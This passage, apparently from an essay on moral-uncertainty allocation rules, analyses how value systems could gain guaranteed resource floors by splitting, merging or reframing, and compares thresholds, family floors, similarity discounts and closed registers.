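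But Steven Sloman and colleagues found that listing unusual examples of a category could lower its estimated probability, perhaps because the examples drew attention away from more likely ones. A's adherents would therefore do best to list plausible versions of their view, and their rivals would want strange ones included.

These experiments were about facts, so they show only that credences in value systems might have the same fault. If the effect were as large as in the question about deaths, unpacking A would raise the founder's credence in it from 50% to about 63%. After she rescaled her credences to total 100%, A would have 55.7% and a floor of 11.1 points instead of 10, and D would fall from 5% to 4.4%. A would gain much less than the 6.4 points it could gain under equal floors, but slightly more than D's entire floor.

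The founder can reduce the danger by setting credences for broad groups first and dividing each group's total among its variants afterwards. She could also show one set of judges a short list and another set a long one. If the totals differ, she knows the list is affecting the answers. She can't use either method to decide which broad groups to start from.

If a panel sets the credences, the method of combining them also matters. Suppose two panellists each give B 10%. When B splits in two, one gives the parts 8% and 2%, and the other gives them 2% and 8%. Averaging the figures gives each part 5%, so B's total stays at 10%. Multiplying them and taking the square root gives each part 4%, or 8% in total before rescaling, so B's rivals would have a reason to insist that it was really two systems. Ju and colleagues derive an earlier theorem that supports weighted averaging. When there are at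 least three possibilities and the probabilities add up to 100%, it is the only non-negative method of combining them that makes a group's total depend solely on the total each panellist gave that group.

### Thresholds

If the founder wants a positive minimum anyway, an entry threshold limits the total share of resources that can be guaranteed. Suppose every system with a credence of at least t gets a minimum share of b. Credences add up to 100%, so at most 1/t systems can qualify, and their minimum shares can't total more than b/t. With a minimum share of 1% and a threshold of 5%, at most twenty systems can qualify, and their guarantees can take up at most 20% of all resources.

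The threshold doesn't remove the incentive to split. The four original systems would use only 4 points together. If each then split into as many 5% pieces as it could, A would have ten floors, B six, C three and D one. This would restore the proportional floors, so the founder's promise of equal floors would have gained small systems nothing.

D also has no margin above the threshold, so it would lose its floor if A's adherents unpacked their view and D's credence fell to 4.4%. Two movements with 3% each would fail separately but could qualify by registering together. A threshold therefore encourages small systems to merge while large ones split.

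It would also come under political pressure. The Northwest Ordinance of 1787 let a territory in the American Midwest claim statehood once it had 60,000 free inhabitants, and later politicians often used this figure as a guide elsewhere. Congress admitted Nevada in 1864, during the Civil War, although even the 1870 census counted only about 42,000 people there.

### Families and discounts for similarity

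The founder could give one floor to each family of similar views. If A's four versions count as one family, they share 5 points, and splitting A further would not increase that total. She should divide a family's floor in proportion to credence, because under equal division a version could increase its share of the floor by splitting.

This moves the argument to what counts as a family, where a careless merger can do as much damage as a successful split. B and C, for example, both saturate and both care about places near home. Grouping them would halve their combined floors from 10 points to 5, although they have 94% of all adherents. A's adherents would gain without having to split anything.

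With a discount for similarity, the founder doesn't have to choose between one floor and several. She rates how similar each pair of entries is, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). She then divides each entry's weight by the sum of its ratings, including a 1 for its similarity to itself. Suppose A's four versions have nothing in common with B, C or D.

| Similarity between A's four versions | Combined weight of the four | A's total floor |
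|---|---|---|
| 1 (identical) | 1 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 1.08 | 5.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 7 |
| 0 (unrelated) | 4 | 11.4 |

With a rating of 0.9, for example, each version has a weight of 1/(1 + 3 × 0.9) = 0.27. Splitting into near-copies therefore adds almost no weight, but the versions gain weight as their views diverge.

The ratings need evidence. The founder could ask one version's adherents how good they would find a galaxy run by another version, compared with one they ran themselves. They would claim that it was worth almost nothing, in order to collect more. Before granting the floors, she could test this claim by offering to cancel the other version's floor and add a fifth of it to theirs. They should accept if they really valued the other version's galaxies at only a tenth of their own, but they would lose by accepting if they valued them at nine-tenths. She couldn't use this offer routinely,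 though, because a genuine minority would lose its floor whenever a hostile related version accepted.

### Closing the register

A closed register prevents any later splitting, including by copied digital minds. It also makes an equal component safer. Ju and colleagues show that, with a fixed list of three or more claimants and several conditions of fairness and consistency, claimants can't gain from a mixture of equal and proportional division by shifting claims among themselves. In the half-equal, half-credence mixture, for example, B and C together get 9.5 points however they divide their combined credence of 45%.

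Guaranteeing a minimum by topping up small shares doesn't have this property. With a minimum of 3 points, C and D get 3 each. If they rewrite their doctrines so that all of D's credence moves to C, C then has 20% and gets 3.4 points. D still gets 3, so the pair gains 0.4. When the register is closed, this is a reason to prefer giving every system a base plus a proportional share, as the Cambridge Compromise does.

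If the founder announced a closing date, groups would rush to split before it. The founder could instead use old censuses, membership records and books to recognise only distinctions that people made before anyone proposed floors. This would be hard to manipulate, but the result would depend on historical accidents. If C's adherents divided over their holy days a century ago, they might count as two systems. A movement as new as D might not appear in the records, and would then have to rely on whatever the trustees had reserved for late arrivals.

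Existing members could also vote on whether to admit newcomers. The United States Constitution forbids carving a new state out of an existing one without the consent of both that state's legislature and Congress. With a fixed pool, however, every newcomer reduces the floors existing members could expect, giving them a reason to reject honest applicants as well as fragments.

### What the advance rule leaves

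The advance rule removes much of the reward for splitting because it counts floors towards a system's final share. Suppose each entry has a fixed floor of 5 points, and the later credences are again 80% for A, 10% each for B and C, and zero for D. Under the additive rule, registering as four systems would raise A's final share from 69 points to 72. Under the advance rule, A would finish with 76 either way, because its four floors total only 20 points, far less than it is owed.

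D, by contrast, would keep 20 points instead of 5 under either rule if it had registered as four systems. Under the advance rule, this would reduce A's share from 76 points to 64, and B's and C's from 9.5 each to 8. The incentive to split therefore remains mainly for systems that expect to lose, though confident adherents still have some reason to split. If A's adherents saw a 5% chance of ending with no credence, and otherwise expected to be owed more than their floors, three extra floors would be worth 0.75 points to them on average.

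Adherents who expect their system to win could still gain by splitting it. Suppose A's adherents register it as four systems, and the inquiry later gives all of A's 80% credence to one of them. The other three have no credence, so they keep their 5 points each, as D does. That leaves 80 points to divide in the ratio 80:10:10. The winning version gets 64, so A's adherents have 79 in total, 3 more than if they had not split.

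South Korea's two main parties used this method in the 2020 parliamentary election. Under a new system, a party that won many local districts received fewer of the seats reserved for party lists. Each main party set up a separate party that ran only for list seats and so had no district wins to reduce its share. The two new parties won 36 of the 47 list seats, and both merged with their parent parties within two months.

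Giving each family one floor would prevent this if the founder could identify the families in advance. If she couldn't, the trustees could look at how floor-holders had behaved by the time of the release. Those that had pooled their resources, always voted together or merged would count as one system, and all their floors would count towards one final share. A's adherents would then be back at 76 points. This check wouldn't correct for D's extra floors, because D is owed nothing from which the trustees could deduct them.
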